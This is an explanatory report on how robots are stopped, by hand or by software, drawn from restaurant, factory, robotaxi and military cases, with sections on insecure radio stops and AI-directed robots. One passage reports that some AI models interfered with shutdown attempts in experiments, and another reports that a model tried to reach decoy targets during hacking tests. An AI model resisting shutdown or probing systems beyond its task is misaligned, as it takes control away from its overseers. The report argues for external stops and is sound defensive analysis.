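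One employee tried to pull the robot away and couldn't. Two more joined in, and all three had to keep ducking to avoid its arms. They held it by a strap on its neck, according to The American Bazaar, and one of them repeatedly tried to shut it off with an app (SFist, 2026). The robot kept marching in place while they held it. According to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, it kept moving for about a minute after hitting the table, then froze in the middle of a dance move when staff deactivated it.

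Employees blamed the incident on human error, and one said that someone had "pressed the ‘crazy dance’ in a tight space", according to The Daily Beast. Haidilao told NBC News that the robot was not malfunctioning, and that its movements were affected by limited space after staff moved it closer to the table at a guest's request. Both accounts could be true, since both mention the limited space. Neither involves a software fault, although KTVU considered the question open.

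Nobody has confirmed the robot's model. According to The American Bazaar, it looks like an AgiBot X2, which weighs about 35 kilograms. If it was an X2, it had an emergency stop. AgiBot's user manual says the operator triggers the stop by pressing several buttons together on the handheld remote, which is a games controller. An untrained waiter would be unlikely to find it. NBC's technology analyst said that the robot should have a kill switch but that the staff did not seem to know how to use it. Viewers cannot tell from the video whether the robot had a stop control that nobody reached for.

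The X2's emergency stop removes torque from every joint, so the robot collapses. This robot froze instead, which suggests that staff used an ordinary command and the motors kept their power, although the strap might also have held up a limp robot. A collapse could have been worse than the dance, because the tables in a hot-pot restaurant hold boiling soup.

AgiBot recommends at least a metre of clear floor around the X2, warns against using it in cramped or crowded places, and prohibits people from intervening by hand while it is running. The advice on space and crowding is hard to follow in a dining room, and the staff broke the ban on intervening because they had no quicker way to protect the diners. The incident ended with a few spilled sauces and no injuries.

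### Other performances

In March 2026, a humanoid robot was performing spins and kicks inside a cordon at a shopping mall in Shaanxi, China, when its arm hit a child in the face. Handlers rushed in to restrain it, but holding it did not stop its routine, according to Asianet Newsable, which says the robot was probably a Unitree G1.

Two similar accidents followed. On 1 June, a robot kicked a boy in the abdomen at a tourist attraction without clear barriers in Xinjiang, according to the AI Incident Database. He was not seriously hurt, but his mother thought the staff reacted slowly, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. At a science museum in Hubei, a Unitree robot doing martial arts kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth, according to OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026).

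A faster stop would hardly have helped these children, because a kick is over before a handler can react. Stopping the robot can prevent a second blow, but the only reliable protection is keeping people at a distance.

A technician apparently shut down a robot at another Chinese show in April after it began to flail its limbs among a group of dancers. The dancers kept out of its way and went on dancing until it was shut down, and nobody was hurt, according to Mail.ru's *Робот в Китае «сошел с ума» и напал на танцовщиц во время шоу*, which relays a Daily Mail report. The Mail.ru article does not say how the technician shut it down or how long that took.

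Humanoids also stop by falling over. *Falling and Colliding*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that a robot and an elderly spectator collided in a mall in Chengdu in February and both fell. The organisers then ended the show, and the spectator went to hospital. A few days earlier, a humanoid made by the carmaker XPeng fell and staff dragged it away.

### Deaths in factories

Official investigators have examined factory accidents far more thoroughly than anyone has examined the restaurant video. Several deaths happened because workers entered a robot's cell without cutting the robot's power.

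In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, went to check a faulty robot. Opening the gate in its fence would have cut the power, but he apparently climbed over the fence and then switched the robot on by accident. Its arm pinned him against another machine. Other workers could not stop the robot because they did not know how it worked.

Three years later, a robot in Michigan pinned a die-casting operator against a steel pole while he was clearing scrap metal from the floor. He died five days afterwards. The American occupational health institute NIOSH investigated. Someone had installed the pole to limit the arm's travel, but it also created a place where the arm could crush a person.

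In June 2016 a production line at a car-parts factory in Alabama stopped because of a sensor fault. Regina Elsea and several colleagues went into the cell to clear it. Nobody had locked out the power, and the robot restarted and crushed her. The company, Ajin USA, later pleaded guilty to a federal charge over her death.

Larry Layne of NIOSH counted 41 deaths involving robots at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In 78 percent of them the robot struck the worker, and many of those accidents happened during maintenance. The count covers only deaths, so it leaves out cases where someone pressed the emergency stop in time.

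### Street robots and the people around them

Robots on pavements and roads are not fenced off from the public, and some people attack them. In 2017 police in Mountain View, California, said a drunk man had knocked down a 300-pound (136-kilogram) security robot (forum thread, *Patrol Robot Knocked Down by Drunk Guy*). In the same year another robot of that model rolled into a fountain in Washington, DC, without being pushed. People have also kicked and overturned delivery robots, but operators publish few figures on this.

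Protesters in San Francisco used traffic cones to immobilise driverless taxis in the summer of 2023. This worked only because the cars' software responded to the cones by waiting, and the cars drove on undamaged after somebody removed them. In February 2024 a crowd in the city's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo taxi and destroyed it by setting it on fire, a method that would have worked on any car.

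Driverless taxis have also stopped without being attacked. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City & County of San Francisco, 2023) reports that the city's records showed incidents lasting from minutes to hours. Cruise, then one of the two main operators, did not disclose how long its cars' unexpected stops lasted.

### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars had charged batteries and working motors, but the traffic lights were dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the responses were delayed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during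 crises* (2026).

Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, according to city officials who cited the company's data in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Those stops add up to at least 53 hours. A summary of a later hearing by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says that over 1,500 taxis stalled. That figure probably refers to stops rather than cars, because Waymo had only a little more than 800 vehicles in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

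People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 of the stoppages, or about 4 percent. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another got in the way of firefighters heading to the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone with the company, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company.

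The mayor then asked Waymo's co-chief executive to halt the service. The company agreed and announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m., Mission Local (2025) reported. According to Gizmodo, it told its cars to pull over and park, then sent them back to their depots in groups. The service resumed the next day. Waymo had deliberately stopped hundreds of robots by software, faster than crews with tow trucks could have. But this required a working connection and the operator's cooperation. If the blackout had also taken down the wireless networks, the cars might have been unable to receive any remote help, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre.

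The failure in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 began inside the robotaxi system. People started reporting stalled Apollo Go taxis, which the internet company Baidu operates, at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). Police counted more than 100 stopped cars and blamed a "system malfunction". Caixin puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet at over 1,000, so perhaps a tenth of it stopped. The cars apparently stopped themselves for safety in response to the fault. Customer service staff mentioned network problems, EVMagz reports, but Baidu had not confirmed a cause at the time.

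Stopping put some passengers at risk. Some were stranded in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and were afraid to get out, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). One passenger read on the screen that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. That passenger's door opened normally. According to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, other passengers waited for hours, and videos showed that vehicles had hit some of the taxis from behind. Police reported no injuries.

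Some of Waymo's robotaxis ran out of battery on 4 July 2026 while idling in gridlock caused by crowds leaving San Francisco's fireworks. They blocked traffic for hours and had to be towed, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

### Ground robots in war

Armies have the strongest reasons to stop robots, but little incentive to publish how often they succeed. In the Second World War, the German army used the Goliath, a small tracked vehicle that carried explosives and was controlled through a trailing cable. During the Warsaw Uprising of 1944, Polish fighters stopped some Goliaths by cutting their cables.

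The best published figures on a modern robot concern the Uran-9, an armed Russian machine that the army tried out in Syria. In 2018 a Russian military research institute reported that operators had lost control of it 19 times, 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Its radio link worked over only a few hundred metres among low buildings. The institute also found faults in the running gear, sensors and gun. As in the earlier field studies of unmanned vehicles, the robot could stop without an enemy hitting it.

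Enemy fire has also stopped robots. In March 2024, Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian tracked robots armed with grenade launchers near the village of Berdychi. Both sides now use ground robots widely, but their claims about losses are hard to verify. It is also often unclear whether an abandoned robot had a flat battery, a jammed control link or a broken track.

### The cases compared

The table lists cases in which a robot stopped, with the time where there is a usable report of it.

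| Case | What stopped the robot | Physical or software | Deliberate? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, 1944 | Severed control cable | Physical | Yes | Not stated |
| Alabama factory, 2016 | Response to a sensor fault | Software | No | Not stated; it restarted |
| Mountain View, 2017 | A man knocked it over | Physical | Yes | At once |
| Washington, 2017 | Fall into a fountain | Physical | No | At once |
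| Syria, reported 2018 | Lost radio link | Physical, probably buildings | No | Up to 1.5 hours |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Traffic cones | Both | Yes | Until somebody removed them |
| San Francisco, February 2024 | Fire | Physical | Yes | Permanent |
| Berdychi, 2024 | Drone attack | Physical | Yes | Permanent |
| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Cars waited at dark signals | Both | No | 2 minutes or longer |
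| Waymo's suspension, 2025 | Order to park | Software | Yes | Until the next day |
| Chengdu, 2026 | Collision and fall | Physical | No | At once |
| Cupertino, 2026 | Command after restraint failed | Software, probably | Yes | About a minute after the impact |
| Wuhan, 2026 | Suspected system failure | Software | No | Hours for some passengers |
| Chinese dance show, 2026 | Technician's shutdown | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
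| San Francisco, July 2026 | Empty batteries | Physical | No | Hours |

Purely physical causes outnumber software ones among the cases in the table, but these cases are a poor guide to how robots usually stop. Bystanders film robots that hit a table or burn in the street. Routine stops, such as a technician pausing an arm from a handheld unit or an emergency stop working as intended, are rarely filmed or reported, and they must be far more common.

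The table omits covert code for a different reason. Such code can go unnoticed, as Triton did until it caused a shutdown. The table also omits cases where manufacturers disabled machines remotely, some of which would count as deliberate software stops.

The public record is incomplete even for well-known cases. Waymo at first declined to say how many cars had stalled in the blackout, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The figure of nearly 1,600 stoppages came out later. Some entries in public incident databases are machine-written summaries of news reports, including the OECD's entry on Cupertino, *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California*. It treats the need to restrain the robot as a sign of "a malfunction or failure to control", but does not establish the disputed cause.

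Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times nothing went wrong. The data from the San Francisco blackout come closest to providing both counts, with nearly 1,600 stoppages and more than 7,000 dark signals crossed. But the stoppages cannot simply be divided by the crossings, because some cars may have stopped in traffic jams far from a dark signal.

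## When is a physical stop better than a software one?

Suppose a wheeled robot in a warehouse is pushing over a rack of shelves. A worker next to it can press the red button on its body, and a supervisor in the control room can send it a stop command. The worker should obviously press the button. The choice is harder when nobody is near the robot, or when a thousand robots have the same fault.

### Access, speed and knowledge

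A physical stop is better for bystanders, because they are within reach of the robot but have no account for stopping it through software. Owners have an account but are often somewhere else, so a software stop suits them better.

Distance also decides whether a physical or a software stop is faster. Suppose a worker walks towards the stop button on a robot at 1.4 metres per second, while a supervisor needs 10 seconds to find the robot on a screen and the command takes another second to arrive. The worker is faster only within about 15 metres of the robot. The worker may also reasonably hesitate, because pressing a button on a moving robot means stepping into the space where it can hit someone. A designer can put the button on a wall or a handheld unit instead, but a handheld unit normally needs a radio link, which can fail.

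A person can pull out a robot's battery without knowing anything about its code, but they need to know where the battery is and what the robot will do without it. Most people could guess both for a robot vacuum, but perhaps not for a 90-kilogram humanoid that might fall on them. For a trained person, a software stop can be simpler, because one command can start a sequence that an engineer planned, such as lowering a load before the motors lose power.

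### Independence from the fault

Cutting off a robot's energy works whatever its program is doing, whereas a stop command may have to pass through the program that has failed.

This makes a software stop's record in daily use a poor guide to how it will perform in an emergency. Suppose an app's pause command works 999 times out of 1,000 in normal operation, but 30 percent of emergencies happen because the controller has frozen. In those cases the command always fails, so its chance of failing in an emergency is

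0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.001 ≈ 0.30

Suppose a software stop and a separate switch each fail once in 1,000 ordinary uses. If the switch fails for reasons unrelated to the controller, it would still fail in only one emergency in 1,000 when the controller malfunctions, while the software stop could fail more often. The emergency stop on an industrial robot's handheld unit has this kind of independence because it does not share a line with the movement commands, according to *Light Communication for Controlling Industrial Robots* (2022).

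The better stop is the one that does not rely on the faulty part, and that is not always the physical stop. The button on a robot vacuum, for example, usually depends on the main processor. A remote command could bypass that processor if it travelled over its own radio to a relay in the battery pack.

Parts that fail independently by chance may still fail together in an attack. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes an industrial transport robot, able to carry up to 250 kilograms, whose safety PLC cut the motor power when laser scanners detected someone too close. The PLC was separate from the main controller, but both were on the same poorly protected network. An intruder could change the safety program so that the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them, and could also disable the emergency stop. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) concludes more generally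 that safety functions in software need stronger security.

### Selectivity and side effects

*NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remotely operated robot, with arms on a wheeled base, that has both kinds of stop. A wireless software stop makes the arms and head hold their position and cuts power to the base, so that people can push the robot away. A button on the robot cuts the battery power, which shuts down all the motors, the sensors and the control computer.

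A software stop is better for a minor problem because it leaves most of the robot working. A physical stop button is less selective, but it works without the computer. Cutting the battery may also lose unsaved data, including evidence of what went wrong.

Being able to stop some parts of a robot while others keep running matters most when the robot needs power to stay where it is. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) examined a window-cleaning robot that holds onto the glass by suction. It found that a stranger within Bluetooth range could send the robot motor commands, and it warns that an attacker might switch off the suction while the robot is on a window. Unless a safety rope caught it, the robot could fall on someone below. The owner could cause the same fall by using a stop that cuts all power, since that also cuts the suction. A walking robot can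 also fall if it loses power.

### Reversibility and concealment

Whether a stop can be undone depends less on whether it is physical or done in software than on what it changes and who is allowed to reset it. A software pause and a pulled plug are both easy to undo. Sawing through a cable or corrupting the robot's firmware is harder to undo.

Burro makes wheeled robots that carry loads on farms. According to Burro's *Safety Systems*, pressing a stop button or hitting the front bumper stops the robot and engages its brakes but doesn't cancel its task, so the robot tries to resume once someone clears the stop. This is convenient if a branch touched the bumper, but not if somebody pressed the button because the robot was doing the wrong job. Ding and colleagues used a stricter rule in the Siemens cell, where someone had to clear the area or release the button and then confirm on a control panel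 before the humanoid could move.

It also helps if people can see that a robot has stopped and why. Anyone can see an unplugged cable, but a paused robot may look like one without power. Burro's robots use lights to show whether a pressed button or an obstacle stopped them. A saboteur wants to hide the cause of a stop, and code is much easier to hide than physical damage, as logic bombs show.

### A thousand robots at fifty sites

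A software stop has its clearest advantage in a large fleet. If a company has 1,000 robots spread evenly over 50 sites, with one trained person at each, every person has 20 robots to stop. At one minute per robot, stopping the whole fleet by hand takes 20 minutes.

If the company can also send a central command that reaches 95 percent of the robots within five seconds, only 50 are left to stop by hand. With one of those at each site, all the robots have stopped after about a minute.

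The difference is even larger if we add up how long each robot keeps moving. Stopping every robot by hand means the first one at a site moves for one minute and the last for 20, which comes to 10,500 robot-minutes across the fleet. Sending the central command first reduces the total to about 130.

But the 50 missed robots may not be spread evenly, because a broken network link is more likely to cut off whole sites. The table varies the share of robots that the command reaches and keeps the other assumptions the same, except that it leaves out the five seconds for the command.

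| Share reached by the command | Robots left | Time to finish if they are spread evenly | Time to finish if they are at as few sites as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 200 | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 95% | 50 | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 10 | 1 minute | 10 minutes |

The worst case improves only if the command reaches more than 98 percent of the robots, leaving fewer than 20. A company that relies on a central command therefore still needs people at its sites. At a site without staff, stopping the remaining robots would take longer because someone would have to travel there first.

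An intruder who takes over a central command channel can also reach every robot the operator can. In one test, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues started with a single robotic lawnmower and were then able to send commands to all 267 mowers connected to the maker's server. If a company can stop 1,000 robots in five seconds through one channel, that channel may be the most important one to protect.

### Stops sent by radio

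A handheld wireless stop lets a person halt a machine from a safe distance without a password. But if the radio link is poorly protected, other people can use it too.

Operators of cranes and hoists have used radio remotes for decades. Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications*, tested seven such remotes in a laboratory and on working equipment. All seven accepted copies of earlier commands as genuine. The team could keep a machine switched off indefinitely by misusing the stop signal, and could switch one back on after its operator had pressed the emergency stop. Switching a machine back on is more dangerous, because someone might walk under a load believing the crane is off.

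Some makers had released fixes by the time the report appeared, but installing one can mean climbing to a receiver at the top of a crane. The researchers found a factory crane whose radio remote dated from 2012 and had needed no attention since. Old remotes like it are probably still common.

An automatic safety function can create a similar weakness. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) studied the Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery. Its software halts the whole system if someone commands an arm to move too fast or leave its permitted area. The team showed that an attacker on the network could trigger this halt repeatedly, making the robot unusable. During an operation, that could harm the patient.

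People have misused remote stops on railways. In Poland, unauthorised radio signals stopped 25 trains in four regions on a single day, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023). In April 2026, a false alarm halted three high-speed trains in Taiwan, and investigators suspect a 23-year-old student, according to *Student who allegedly disrupted rail network on bail* (Shan, 2026). heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system* puts the number of trains at four. The American cybersecurity agency CISA warns in its *ICS Advisory* of a weakness in the radio link to a device that controls brakes at the rear of trains. CISA says an outsider could disrupt operations or possibly overwhelm the brakes.

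Authentication, which lets a receiver check who sent a command, prevents most of these attacks, and it needn't use much processing power or memory. When Bonaci and colleagues encrypted the data passing between surgeon and robot, the processor load didn't noticeably rise and memory use grew by about 3,000 kilobytes. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (Beuster, Cammin and colleagues, 2024) describes a portable stop switch with encryption and authentication that a worker can carry between production cells. So radio controls don't have to be as insecure as the crane remotes. Encryption can't get a stop command through a jammed channel, though.

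### Stops that need no command

The usual defense against jamming is a watchdog that halts the machine when regular messages from the handheld unit stop arriving. The machine then stops whether someone presses the button, the unit's battery runs down or the channel is jammed. If the machine also checks who sent each message, an outsider can still stop it by jamming but cannot make it move, which is the safer way to fail for most machines.

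How often bad reception causes a false stop depends on the watchdog's limit. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) gives a typical interval of 4 to 8 milliseconds between messages and a watchdog limit below 30. Suppose a unit sends a message every 8 milliseconds, the link loses 1 percent of them at random, and the limit is 30 milliseconds. Three losses in a row trigger a stop, which happens about

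(1 / 0.008) × 0.01³ = 0.000125

times per second, or once every 2.2 hours. Raising the limit to 38 milliseconds means that it takes four losses in a row, and the false stops fall to about one every nine days. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so an actual machine would probably stop more often than this.

A permission that a server must keep renewing works the same way over longer periods. If the 1,000 robots in the example needed a renewal every minute, any that lost their connection and missed the central command would stop by themselves within a minute. The company would no longer need a person at every site. But all 1,000 would also stop if the server failed, and malicious code in a robot might remove the check.

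Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that withdrawing permission from a robot is different from detecting a fault in it, because the robot may be working perfectly. It may also be in the middle of an action that is dangerous to interrupt, so engineers need to decide in advance how it should end each action. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random moments during testing and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan.

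The right plan depends on the machine. The table gives plausible responses to a lost signal when the rest of the robot still works.

| Machine | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Switch off the motors | Nothing can fall |
| Factory arm | Brake, then remove the power | Holding brakes support the arm |
| Delivery robot crossing a road | Reach the pavement, then stop | A car could hit it on the road |
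| Window cleaner | Stop moving but keep the suction on | It needs suction to stay on the glass |
| Walking robot with a box | Stand still, put the box down and sit | It needs power to balance |
| Surgical robot | Hold the instruments still | A sudden movement could injure the patient |

The best response may change if something else has failed too. A delivery robot that has lost both its connection and its cameras should probably stop where it is, even on the road, because it can no longer see what it might run into.

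### When an AI system directs the robot

Some robots now get their instructions from an AI system, such as a language model that turns "clear the table" into a series of movements. Telling such a robot to stop works only if the system understands the request and acts on it. It might misunderstand, or follow text planted by an attacker instead. In laboratory experiments, some AI models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

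A stop that works only if the AI system carries it out is weaker than one the system cannot interfere with. The system should not, for example, have the password to the safety PLC or be able to send the reset command. A robot with hands might also release a latched stop button or, if it can swap its own batteries, put a fresh one into another robot. This is unlikely with today's machines, but requiring a key for the reset would be a cheap precaution.

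OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some evidence about external stops, from AI systems that work on computers rather than robots. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation and placed decoy targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to access the decoys in 56 percent of the tests. Its successor, Astra, never did. OpenAI still runs separate monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it automatically, and it describes training a model to behave well as only one layer of safety. The case for an external stop is at least as strong for a machine that can injure people.

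Cutting the power to one robot doesn't stop an AI system that runs in a data centre and directs hundreds of others. The owner also needs a way to disconnect that system from the whole fleet. Each robot then needs a safe response to losing the connection, or it may carry on with its last instruction.

### AI and the cost of attacks

AI is also reducing the effort needed to attack software. Most of that effort comes at the start, when someone has to study the target and find a flaw. Attacking each further copy of the same robot adds very little. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that this initial effort has led attackers to concentrate on widely used systems, and that AI agents are now reducing it.

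If the initial work costs F and the attacker gains g from each robot, the attack pays only when the number of robots is greater than

F / g

For example, if an attack costs $100,000 up front and nets $50 per robot, the attacker needs more than 2,000 robots to profit. If AI reduces the initial cost to $10,000, the threshold falls to 200. Robots that were too rare to be worth attacking may therefore become targets.

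The best evidence on robots themselves is the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. They used an AI tool to find 38 flaws in the lawnmower, the window cleaner and a powered exoskeleton, and estimate that it worked three to five times faster than experts. They also write that such findings would once have taken months. That is hard to reconcile with their own comparison, in which a separate human-led team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. The times were not controlled measurements, people guided the AI throughout, and the lead author's company sells robot security. The study shows that AI can find flaws in badly protected robots, but not how much money it saves an attacker.

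Evidence from outside robotics is stronger. In September 2026 OpenAI classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also needs far less computation to do this than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI restricts access to these abilities, and its tests involved browsers and operating systems, which are much better protected than the robots in these studies.

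Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models beat that trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, in one of the institute's simulations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

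AI tools that can find software flaws strengthen the case for at least one stop that has no network connection. A hardwired button that cuts power to the motors contains no code for them to search for flaws. Makers can use the same tools to find weaknesses before criminals do, but that helps only if somebody then repairs the robots, and a technician may not visit a crane's receiver for years.
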